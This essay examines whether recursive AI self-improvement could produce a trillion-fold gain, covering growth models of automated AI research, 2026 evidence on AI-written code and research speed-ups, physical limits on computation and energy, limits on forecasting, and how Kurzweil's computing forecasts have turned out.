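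Ord thinks generation time probably has a lower limit. A new way of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better training method takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its ability, so repeatedly improving them would soon stop helping. He sketches a course in which progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as machines shorten each generation. It then settles into a faster exponential when generation time can shrink no further, and finally levels off near some ceiling.

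Measurements of present progress cannot settle how far an intelligence explosion would go. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the entire future course of the feedback loop, and better returns later can offset poor returns in one stretch. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. In many economic models, this acceleration would imply growth towards infinity. If the pattern continued, capability would pass a trillion times its starting value in under three years, but it would never become infinite. Ord counts measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, but adds that small differences near the borderline can greatly change the outcome and that present measurements of AI ability are rough.

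### Forty doublings with and without a floor

Solomonoff devised the best-known model of a shrinking loop, and Ord retells it in a simple form. Suppose that computers have been doubling in speed every two years, and that AI programs take over the research that makes this happen. Each doubling then doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, which add up to 4 years. In the growth equation, r is 2.

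Forty doublings would take 80 years at the original pace and just under 4 years in this model. The last twenty, from a million-fold to a trillion-fold, take about two minutes in total, and the fortieth takes roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. No factory could design and build a new generation of computers in that time, so the model needs a floor, meaning a minimum time per doubling. The next table shows how long forty doublings take if each takes half as long as the one before until the doubling time reaches the floor.

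| Shortest possible doubling | Time for forty doublings |
|---|---|
| Two years (no acceleration) | 80 years |
| One year | 41 years |
| Six months | 22 years |
| One month | 6.8 years |
| One day | 4.1 years |
| No floor | Just under 4 years |

With a floor of one month, the first five doublings take almost four years and the other thirty-five take nearly three. With a floor of six months, most of the 22 years pass after acceleration has stopped. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly one can make and install a better computer or train a better system once thinking is no longer the slowest step, and the growth equation doesn't include that. The floor matters less if acceleration is gentler. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, forty doublings would take nearly 20 years with or without a one-month floor.

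Solomonoff's original 1985 version was more detailed and much more cautious. He modeled the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and let it grow with the money spent on machines and the computing power each dollar bought. The price of computing fell faster as the community grew. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.51 years.

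He did not believe in the infinity. Such results in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its cost had fallen only because engineers kept replacing one technology with another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For the version with an eleven-year wait, he was willing to forecast growth by a factor of at least 100, which is ten orders of magnitude short of a trillion.

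### A simulation with guessed limits

Davidson and Houlden's model is the most useful recent one for this question because it sets an upper limit on growth and gives probabilities. They start when AI can take over all the research at an AI company, which they represent by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power constant and simulate improvements only in software, which includes training data and methods as well as code.

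In what is known as a Monte Carlo simulation, they ran the model many times and drew the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible. The ranges were:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Doublings of software per doubling of total research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
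| Doublings of pace per doubling of parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Progress accelerates only when software doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. To estimate this number, Davidson and Houlden started with data on computer vision, where efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised the estimate to 2.8 because efficient training also makes systems more capable, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would not be growing, to 1.7 because the hardware's scale would be fixed, and to 1.2 because researchers would already have made the easier discoveries. The adjustments nearly cancel, but each is a judgement, and several are bigger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle values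 correspond to an r of only 1.05 in the growth equation.

In the model, progress slows as software approaches its limits, because further improvements get harder. To estimate how far away those limits are, Davidson and Houlden first guessed that the first fully automated research systems would need between a hundred and a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then listed ways to learn more efficiently than a brain does, such as studying far more material, or material that was better chosen and explained. The upper guesses multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

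In 57 percent of the runs, the simulated company took a year or less to make at least three years of progress at the recent overall pace. In 18 percent, it made at least ten years of progress in that time. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to about 60 and 20 percent and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

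A trillion-fold gain in effective compute equals twelve years of progress at the recent rate, so in this model the chance of reaching it within a single year is below one in five. Davidson and Houlden drew the distance to the limits of software uniformly from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so in about six runs out of ten software cannot reach a trillion-fold gain, however strong the feedback is. The model is therefore much more informative about how fast a company would approach the limits than about how far away they are, because the distance is an assumption.

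They guessed this distance. For example, they estimate that better data might improve learning by a factor of 3 to 300, but they have no law or measurement that rules out a factor of 3 million. Davidson accepts that the real uncertainty is wider than the simulated range. He argues that the guesses still contain some information, because he got them by asking people with relevant expertise, and that a rough estimate with visible assumptions is more useful than none. When he reran the model with the top of the range raised by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years' progress rose from about 15 percent to about 25 percent.

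This is a good defence of the modest conclusion that progress might be several times faster for a year, because that conclusion holds wherever the limits are within a broad range. It gives much less support to any particular number near the top of that range. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is fewer than ten doublings in seven years, and a trillion-fold gain would require about 40.

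### Would the loop run out of force?

The economist Robin Hanson has long stressed the difference between a one-off gain and a higher rate of growth. Replacing human researchers with faster machines might make progress eight times as fast, but that alone is no reason to expect it to become sixteen times as fast later. Davidson and Houlden account for this by separating the immediate speed-up from the returns that determine what happens next. Even a single gain could be enough for a trillion-fold increase, which takes about forty doublings. If doublings that used to take two years took a tenth as long from then on, forty of them would take eight years. Hanson is sceptical about runaway self-improvement, but in his own model of an economy staffed by simulated human brains, output doubles every few months without any mind becoming cleverer than a person.

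The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks slow progress, so a claim of sustained acceleration needs far stronger evidence than its defenders have given. The growth models include the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which is β in Jones's equation and prevents acceleration if it is larger than λ. The defenders' best reply is that in every industry economists have studied, the researchers were people, whose number did not rise automatically with each discovery. Thorstad's argument remains strong against a trillion-fold forecast in particular, because λ would have to stay larger than β through most of the forty doublings that such an increase requires.

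In a 2018 post, Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) suggested a much weaker kind of feedback. Computers became exponentially faster for over thirty years, while the ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after a time T it has grown only as T × log(T), hardly faster than linearly. A trillion-fold increase would then take at least tens of billions of times as long as the first doubling. The evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale, since the ratings are themselves logarithms. But CITP is right that Good had no grounds for writing that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since he left open how difficult later designs would be.

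The post also makes a comparison with computing, which it estimates improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades. That is about thirty-three doublings, while a trillion-fold increase takes about forty. The improvement mattered a great deal, but it did not transform human life in nearly the same proportion, because people had to find uses for the extra power. Machines that could find the uses themselves might do better, so the comparison is more a reason for caution about what a trillion-fold increase would bring than grounds for predicting failure.

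Computing power for experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. AI researchers learn what works by training models, and a laboratory with a million times as many researchers but the same computers could not run a million times as many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. According to Davidson and Houlden's summary, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. If they are right, it would end at least eleven orders of magnitude short of a trillion-fold increase.

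The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it always can to some degree. With the middle values in their model, a hundredfold increase in thought raises research input tenfold, however scarce experiments are. In a model where the two are strict complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, extra thought adds nothing once computing power runs short. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which assumption is closer to the truth by studying how AI companies responded to changing prices for labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the findings were inconclusive.

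Cleverer researchers might get more out of the same computers by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making fewer mistakes. Five AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite expected full automation to make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. So they seem to think the need for experiments would limit the speed-up but not prevent it. But their estimates are for the first effects of automation. Over forty doublings, the ratio of thinking to experiments would change by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has experience of a laboratory where that has happened.

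The models usually leave out an economic loop that could bypass the bottleneck. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computers and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can produce acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but they expect it to work more slowly because it depends on sales, investment and construction.

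### What the evidence of 2026 shows about the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the software loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or computers. They multiplied three effects: how much software efficiency improves with more research, how much research increases as AI becomes more capable, and how much capability increases as software becomes more efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

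Cunningham and colleagues set the response of efficiency to research at 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. The response of research to capability would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, which means that a one-point rise on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the increase has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That would give the loop about three-fifths of the strength it needs, and they think it has been getting stronger.

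This conclusion could change because the inputs are so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency, counting every kind of improvement, rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. It is just as possible that the 15 percent threshold is too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

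AI companies' own figures show how widely their staff now use AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. These figures measure code output and AI use, not research progress. Self-reported estimates of the effect on productivity are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives roughly 4 times.

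A direct test gave a less impressive result. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to try to beat the March 2026 record. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain. The test was narrow, and it was hard because contestants had already found the easy improvements. Stronger models have also appeared since. But unlike a count of lines of code, the test measures actual research results.

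*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) may explain the contrast. It compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot speeds up the harvest at first, but people still have to pick the high fruit. Rapid early gains would then be poor evidence about later ones, unless better robots arrive that can reach higher.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about acceleration in general. They expect spurts of growth, because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than with others. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already uses half of the chips' capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Further progress then depends on parts that AI has not yet learned to improve. The gains might also be largely confined to work with checkable answers, which includes the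 design of faster algorithms. A company could therefore pass the 15 percent threshold and see its progress accelerate for a few doublings, but it could not use that measurement to predict the thirtieth or fortieth.

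## Which limits would hold however intelligent the machines became?

Davidson and Houlden had to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Physics sets more definite limits on computing in general. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd showed that the speed of light and a few other constants of nature limit what any computer can do, whoever designs it, because every computer is a physical object. He could calculate these limits even though, as he acknowledged, nobody knows how people will build computers even ten years ahead.

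### The heat that computing gives off

Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that a computer must give off some heat whenever it performs an operation whose inputs can't be worked out from its output. AND, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. At the level of single particles, physical processes never destroy information, so the missing information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

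Lloyd gives the minimum heat released for each erased bit as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine at that temperature can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 kelvin. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation erases one bit, the Sun could power a billion trillion (10²¹) times that much computing.

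The calculation optimistically assumes that machines capture all the sunlight, use no more energy than Landauer's minimum, and erase only one bit per calculation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows about ten erased bits for a simple arithmetical operation, because two eight-bit numbers go in and only one comes out. That lowers the ratio to 10²⁰, and Kurzweil's higher estimate for a single brain lowers it to 10¹⁷, which is still a hundred thousand times more than a trillion.

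Colder computers could erase more bits with each joule, but they would need a much larger surface to radiate their heat. A shell that radiated the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 30 kelvin, each joule could erase ten times as many bits, but the shell would have to be a hundred times wider, nearly six times as far out as Neptune.

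The same arithmetic gives the minimum power needed for a trillion-fold increase. If each calculation erases ten bits, a trillion times the computing of one brain needs at least 290 megawatts, less than many power stations supply. A trillion times the computing of all human brains needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, about sixteen times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nobody could run that many ordinary computers on the Earth, however well designed, so anyone who forecasts the larger increase must also expect either industry in space or a different kind of computer.

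Kurzweil's forecast of 10⁶⁰ calculations per second for 2099 requires computers that don't erase a bit with every calculation. At 300 kelvin, erasing that many bits each second would take the power output of more than seven trillion Suns, and our galaxy has about 200 billion stars.

### Can computers avoid the heat?

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. An operation such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, and Landauer showed that in principle it need not produce heat. As Lloyd recounts, John von Neumann had suggested in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off heat, which turned out to be false. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that computers could carry out any computation using only reversible steps like NOT. A reversible computer uses energy for each step and then recovers it. Engineers have built circuits on this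 principle that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

With reversible computing, the Sun's 10⁴⁷ limits how many bits can be erased, not how many calculations can be done. But even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing information. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman asked whether a civilisation could think for ever on a finite supply of energy by computing almost without heat. They found a mathematical solution, under certain assumptions about how fast the machines could get rid of the little heat they produced. But they also gave a more general reason why some heat is unavoidable. A mind has to observe the world, and if its memory is finite, it must eventually erase old memories to make room for new ones.

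This objection rules out computing with no heat at all, but it doesn't set a minimum amount. A computer using the Sun's whole output could reach Kurzweil's 10⁶⁰ calculations per second only if at most about one calculation in eight trillion erased a bit. No known law forbids this, though nobody has built anything close to it.

### How much can a kilogram compute?

Lloyd also calculated a speed limit that applies to reversible computers. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first, and that this time gets shorter as the system's energy increases. If each logical operation is such a change, then a computer with energy E can perform at most

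2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum mechanics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It makes no difference whether the designer builds a few fast components or many slow ones, because the energy available to each falls as their number rises.

To reach this limit, the machine would have to convert its entire mass into usable energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, and the memory would be at about a billion degrees. Even if the laptop-sized machine made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would release 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun does.

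Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stores one bit and changes it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil's limit of 10⁴² cps for a kilogram is higher because he assumed about a hundred bits per atom. Even on Lloyd's lower figure, a kilogram could do a hundred trillion times as many calculations as all human brains. But a kilowatt of cooling at room temperature removes the heat from only 3.5 × 10²³ erased bits a second, so no more than about one operation in thirty thousand trillion could erase a bit. Getting data in and out would also be slow, as Lloyd points out. At a trillion bits a second, reading and rewriting a memory with one bit for each of 10²³ atoms would take thousands of years.

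Brains operate far below these limits. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that biological information processing is generally much slower than the energy bound allows, though photosynthesis is an exception. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a human brain is more than thirty orders of magnitude below the bound for its mass.

The energy bound also needs an extra assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose successive states overlap so much that even a long calculation passes through only about three fully distinguishable ones. It can perform any number of operations in roughly the minimum time for changing a single bit, without the extra energy that Lloyd's formula would require. But longer calculations need more components. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't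 limit computing speed, and that a limit also depends on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, reports his point alongside Lloyd's bound. The objection weakens the case for Lloyd's exact number, but it hardly affects forecasts, since heat would stop any ordinary computer long before it reached 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

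### The speed of light

Since no signal travels faster than light, a very large computer cannot think as a single fast mind. Light would take nearly half an hour to cross the shell around the Sun described above. To a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, as in Bostrom's comparison of electronics with neurons, a message to the far side would seem to take more than five hundred years to arrive. The shell could do an enormous amount of thinking, but it would work more like many separate minds exchanging slow messages than like one mind.

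The speed of light also limits growth beyond the solar system. In t years, a civilisation can spread at most t light years, and the volume within that distance grows only as the cube of t. Toby Ord, in his 2026 paper for Forethought, therefore calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic". A trillion-fold increase in volume requires a ten-thousand-fold increase in distance. A civilisation that had spread ten light years in every direction would have to spread to a hundred thousand, which would take at least 99,990 more years. Energy would not grow exactly in step with volume, because stars are not evenly spread, and our galaxy has too few stars for a trillion-fold increase. If each gave as much energy as the Sun, using them all would multiply the solar system's supply by only 200 billion.

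The expansion of the universe sets a final limit. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much energy a civilisation could ever collect if the expansion keeps accelerating as it now seems to. Matter beyond a certain horizon recedes faster than light, so nobody can ever reach it. At most one sixty-fourth of the energy now within that horizon could be collected, because only an eighth of the volume is close enough and the expansion reduces the energy of the returning radiation to an eighth on average. Dividing the collectable energy by the minimum needed to process a bit at the extremely low temperature of an almost empty universe gives about 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. That is close to the upper bound that Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), calculated for everything the universe could have computed since it began.

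Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it would double 400 times in 600 years, enough to turn a single bit into about 10¹²⁰ bits. A trillion-fold increase would take only about 40 doublings, or 60 years at the same rate.

### How much room is left?

These limits are too distant to be much help in predicting the next few decades. Forethought tried to estimate how much further effective compute could grow, starting from 2025 technology.

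| Where the gain comes from | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 (9 to 15) | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, and another 4 to 10 beyond it |
| Better chips | About 6 | From 10¹³ operations per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹, near Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and energy supply 3,000-fold |
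| Solar energy collected in space | 9 more | A further billion-fold rise in energy supply |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude with energy from the Earth and 32 with the Sun's whole output, or one more in each case with Forethought's higher software figure of 13. If effective compute continues to improve AI as it has recently, Forethought expects four "GPT-sized" jumps from software, about two from better chips, and two to five from making more chips, depending on how much of the Sun's energy they could use. Even a civilisation that used all of it would be only about eleven such jumps ahead of the starting point.

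The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and that training a hypothetical future model, which it called GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. The second figure assumes that the step up from GPT-4 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's calculations is worth as much as one of the brain's, training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. The remaining gains come from guesses about better data and learning methods that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation. The resulting estimate runs from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, a millionfold range. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods.

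Five of software's twelve orders of magnitude would only bring machines up to human learning efficiency, so a trillion-fold improvement on today's software would be about a ten-million-fold improvement on the human brain. If the first capable systems were more efficient, that gap would be smaller and software would have less room to improve.

The estimates for hardware have a firmer basis, because they start from measured energy use and known physics. Better chips could give about a three-million-fold gain, and more energy on Earth could give a 300,000-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about a trillion, without any improvement in software. It is much less certain that anyone would build so much. The estimate for energy on Earth depends on people capturing 3,000 times as much energy as they do now, mostly from sunlight, and Forethought deliberately left out regulation and other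 human obstacles.

### Ceilings that AI might reach first

An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of physics. Ord lists several lower ceilings. One is the kind of hardware in use, since even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Forethought cites an estimate that present chip technology can improve about 200-fold, while Landauer's limit would permit about a three-million-fold improvement, so most of the possible improvement requires a new technology. The best possible neural network may likewise be much less capable than some other program running on the same computer.

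Training data could be another limit. Much of what people know depends on context, or is hard to put into words, and the available data contain little of it. Even a very intelligent system might therefore be unable to learn certain skills. Ord also allows that the first AI to improve itself might have some weakness that stops its self-improvement early, or that systems might become harder to improve as they grew larger and more complicated.

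A sufficiently capable machine could break through most of these ceilings by inventing new hardware or gathering the missing data, but a ceiling could stop a machine before it became that capable. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion continues to the limits of intelligence, and then reasoning about the resulting machine as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. If explosions can stall at different points, two of them might end at very different levels of intelligence.

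### What a trillion times more computing buys

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a trillion times more computing makes little difference. Suppose a computer has to find a secret key made of ones and zeros by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a trillion is about forty doublings, so a trillion times more computing allows for a key only about forty bits longer. If a computer could just manage a 60-bit key, one a trillion times more powerful could just manage a 100-bit key.

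Common ciphers use keys of 128 or 256 bits. If testing a key erased only one bit of information, the Sun's output could power a test of every 128-bit key in about three billionths of a second. Testing every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10²² years, two trillion times the age of the universe. Quantum computers would help somewhat. With Lov Grover's search method, running a trillion times as many steps in sequence would extend the length of key that could be searched by about eighty bits, while running a trillion times as many quantum computers for the same time would extend it by only forty.

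The usual reply is that intelligent agents seldom search by brute force, and finding the shortest route through a set of towns shows why. If a computer can check every possible order for 20 towns, one with a trillion times the power can do so for only 28. Yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter. Their methods ruled out vast numbers of routes without examining each one. More intelligent machines would presumably find more methods like this, so the forty-bit figure limits brute-force search, not what machines could solve.

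Some problems would remain hard or impossible even with better methods, though. Mathematicians have proved that playing perfect chess on larger boards with more pieces takes exponentially more time by any method. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A superintelligence could not break a 256-bit key by testing all the keys, but it might find a shortcut, because nobody has proved that today's ciphers have none.

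Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A player who starts chess with only a king cannot force a win against a competent opponent with all their pieces, however much more intelligent the player is, because the position contains no winning moves.

### Forecasting a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Physicists often measure this growth by the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Making the starting data a trillion times more accurate extends an accurate forecast by about 28 of these periods, because e²⁸ is a little over a trillion.

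How much time 28 such periods add to a forecast depends on the system. Errors in the predicted orbits of the inner planets take roughly five million years to grow by that factor, so the improvement would add about 140 million years. Errors grow much faster in forecasts of weather patterns hundreds of kilometres across. If they doubled every two days, a trillion-fold improvement would add about eighty days.

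Even eighty days is too optimistic, because small weather patterns change faster than large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that an error in a small eddy soon spreads to an eddy twice as large, then to one twice as large again, until it spoils the forecast for a whole region. More detailed observations confine the initial error to smaller eddies, but errors spread from those more quickly, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last.

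Suppose an error takes five days to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. In the standard theory of turbulence, the same step starting from eddies half as large takes about 63 percent as long, or a little over three days. The next smaller step takes about two days, and so on. However many steps there are, the total stays below about thirteen and a half days, for the same reason that Solomonoff's endlessly shrinking doublings fit into four years. Observations a thousand times finer than the starting level would extend the forecast to about 99 percent of that limit. Making them a trillion times finer instead would add only about three hours.

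Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, though they disagree about the exact figure. A superintelligence might get closer to that limit than people do, but if Lorenz was right, it could not predict whether rain will fall on a particular street a year from now. It could still predict averages. People can already predict that January in London will be colder than July, because predicting an average does not require tracking every eddy.

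An agent that can act may also need less foresight. A pilot cannot predict each gust but keeps an aircraft level by responding to each one as it comes. Sensitivity to small disturbances can even make a system easier to steer, because a small, well-timed push has a large effect. So the limits on forecasting do not equally limit what machines could bring about.

### Experiments that take their own time

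Some knowledge comes only from watching what happens. Testing directly whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, however clever the doctors are. A mind ten million times faster than a person's would experience that wait as fifty million years. It could run many trials at once, but none of them would finish sooner.

More data also have diminishing value. The random error in an average of independent measurements shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. A trillion times as many measurements would make the average a million times as precise, but would not correct errors caused by a faulty instrument.

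Even a superintelligence would need experiments in unfamiliar fields, though it could learn more from existing evidence. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. A more capable mind might have found the explanation decades sooner. But the theory also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test this. A superintelligence would probably think of other tests, or replace long trials with simulations and early warning signs. To rely on these substitutes, it would have to know how well they match the real results, and in an unfamiliar field someone would have to find that out by experiment.

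Even a short unavoidable delay can cancel most of a huge increase in speed. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can shorten. If thinking becomes a trillion times faster, the project still takes a year, so it finishes only ten times faster. AI research has delays of its own. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, though it expects AI to shorten both.

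### A limit is not a forecast

Calculations like these let us predict some things about a world after the Singularity without understanding how a superintelligence would think. We can be confident from physics and arithmetic that it will not send messages faster than light or test every 256-bit key with the energy of the Sun.

The physics could still be wrong or incomplete. Von Neumann held that every operation must release a minimum amount of heat, but that minimum turned out to apply only to some operations. Jordan found a gap in the argument that energy limits computing speed. In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil speculates that future intelligence might spread into other universes and so exceed any finite level. Forecasters can't rule out such discoveries. But no one has yet found a way around the speed of light or the second law of thermodynamics, and anyone whose forecast relies on one should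 say so.

Even a correct limit only rules outcomes out; it can't be used to predict which of the remaining ones will happen. Since 1905 physicists have had good reason to think that no spacecraft will outrun light, but they couldn't work out from this when people would reach the Moon, and the fastest spacecraft so far has reached less than a thousandth of light speed. Lloyd similarly stresses that no one may ever build a computer that reaches his limits. The known limits allow a trillion-fold increase in computing power, but they are just as consistent with progress that stops at a hundredfold increase.

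## How have long-range forecasts of this kind turned out?

Kurzweil bases his forecast much more on past trends than on the limits of physics. He accepts that nobody can reliably predict which project, company or technical standard will succeed, and he compares them to the molecules of a gas. Predicting the path of one molecule is practically impossible, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. In his view, many unpredictable projects likewise add up to smooth exponential growth in the power of information technology, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns.

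A gas is predictable because its molecules move almost independently, so their irregularities cancel out. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, enough to keep random variation in their average energy below one part in a hundred billion. There are far fewer computing projects, and they depend on one another. Chip makers use similar equipment and run into the same obstacles at the same time. In the mid-2000s, for example, overheating stopped all the leading manufacturers from raising clock speeds as they had for decades.

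Kurzweil's best reply comes from history. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he argues that engineers who reached the limits of one technology were under pressure to find another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He adds that the price-performance of computing kept growing smoothly for 110 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Those shocks hit everyone at once, which is where the comparison with a gas looks weakest. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2007 that computing performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people did sums by hand, so a trillion-fold increase in computing has already happened once.

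That makes another one easier to believe, but a forecaster can't work out from it how long another one would take. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and some of the dates he forecast have now passed.

### Two dated claims about computing power

In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around the end of the decade. He mentioned two Japanese projects with that target. Japan's K computer passed it in November 2011, at 1.05 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on the standard test. His forecast was good for a hundredfold increase, though the date was about a year or two too early.

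Kurzweil had been less accurate in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he predicted twice that speed by 2009. In October 2010, he put the world's fastest machine at about an eighth of the predicted speed, and pointed out that IBM was already building a computer that would reach the predicted speed in 2012.

Supercomputers have since improved more slowly. El Capitan, the fastest in November 2024, was about 166 times as fast as the K computer was thirteen years earlier. Speed therefore doubled every twenty-one months, even though governments were willing to pay for enormous machines.

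Kurzweil also predicted that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would cost about $1,000 by 2020. In September 2020, Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 graphics card at $699. It performs about 3 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second, or 4.3 × 10¹³ per $1,000, so Kurzweil's figure was about 235 times too high. The gap shrinks to a factor of about seven if one instead counts four-bit operations, which are much less precise but usable by some AI programs, and includes a shortcut that skips zeros. The prediction failed even on this generous count, which ignores the cost of the rest of the computer.

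A factor of 235 is almost eight doublings. Kurzweil later reported one doubling every sixteen months for the years since 2005, and at that rate the factor amounts to a delay of about ten and a half years.

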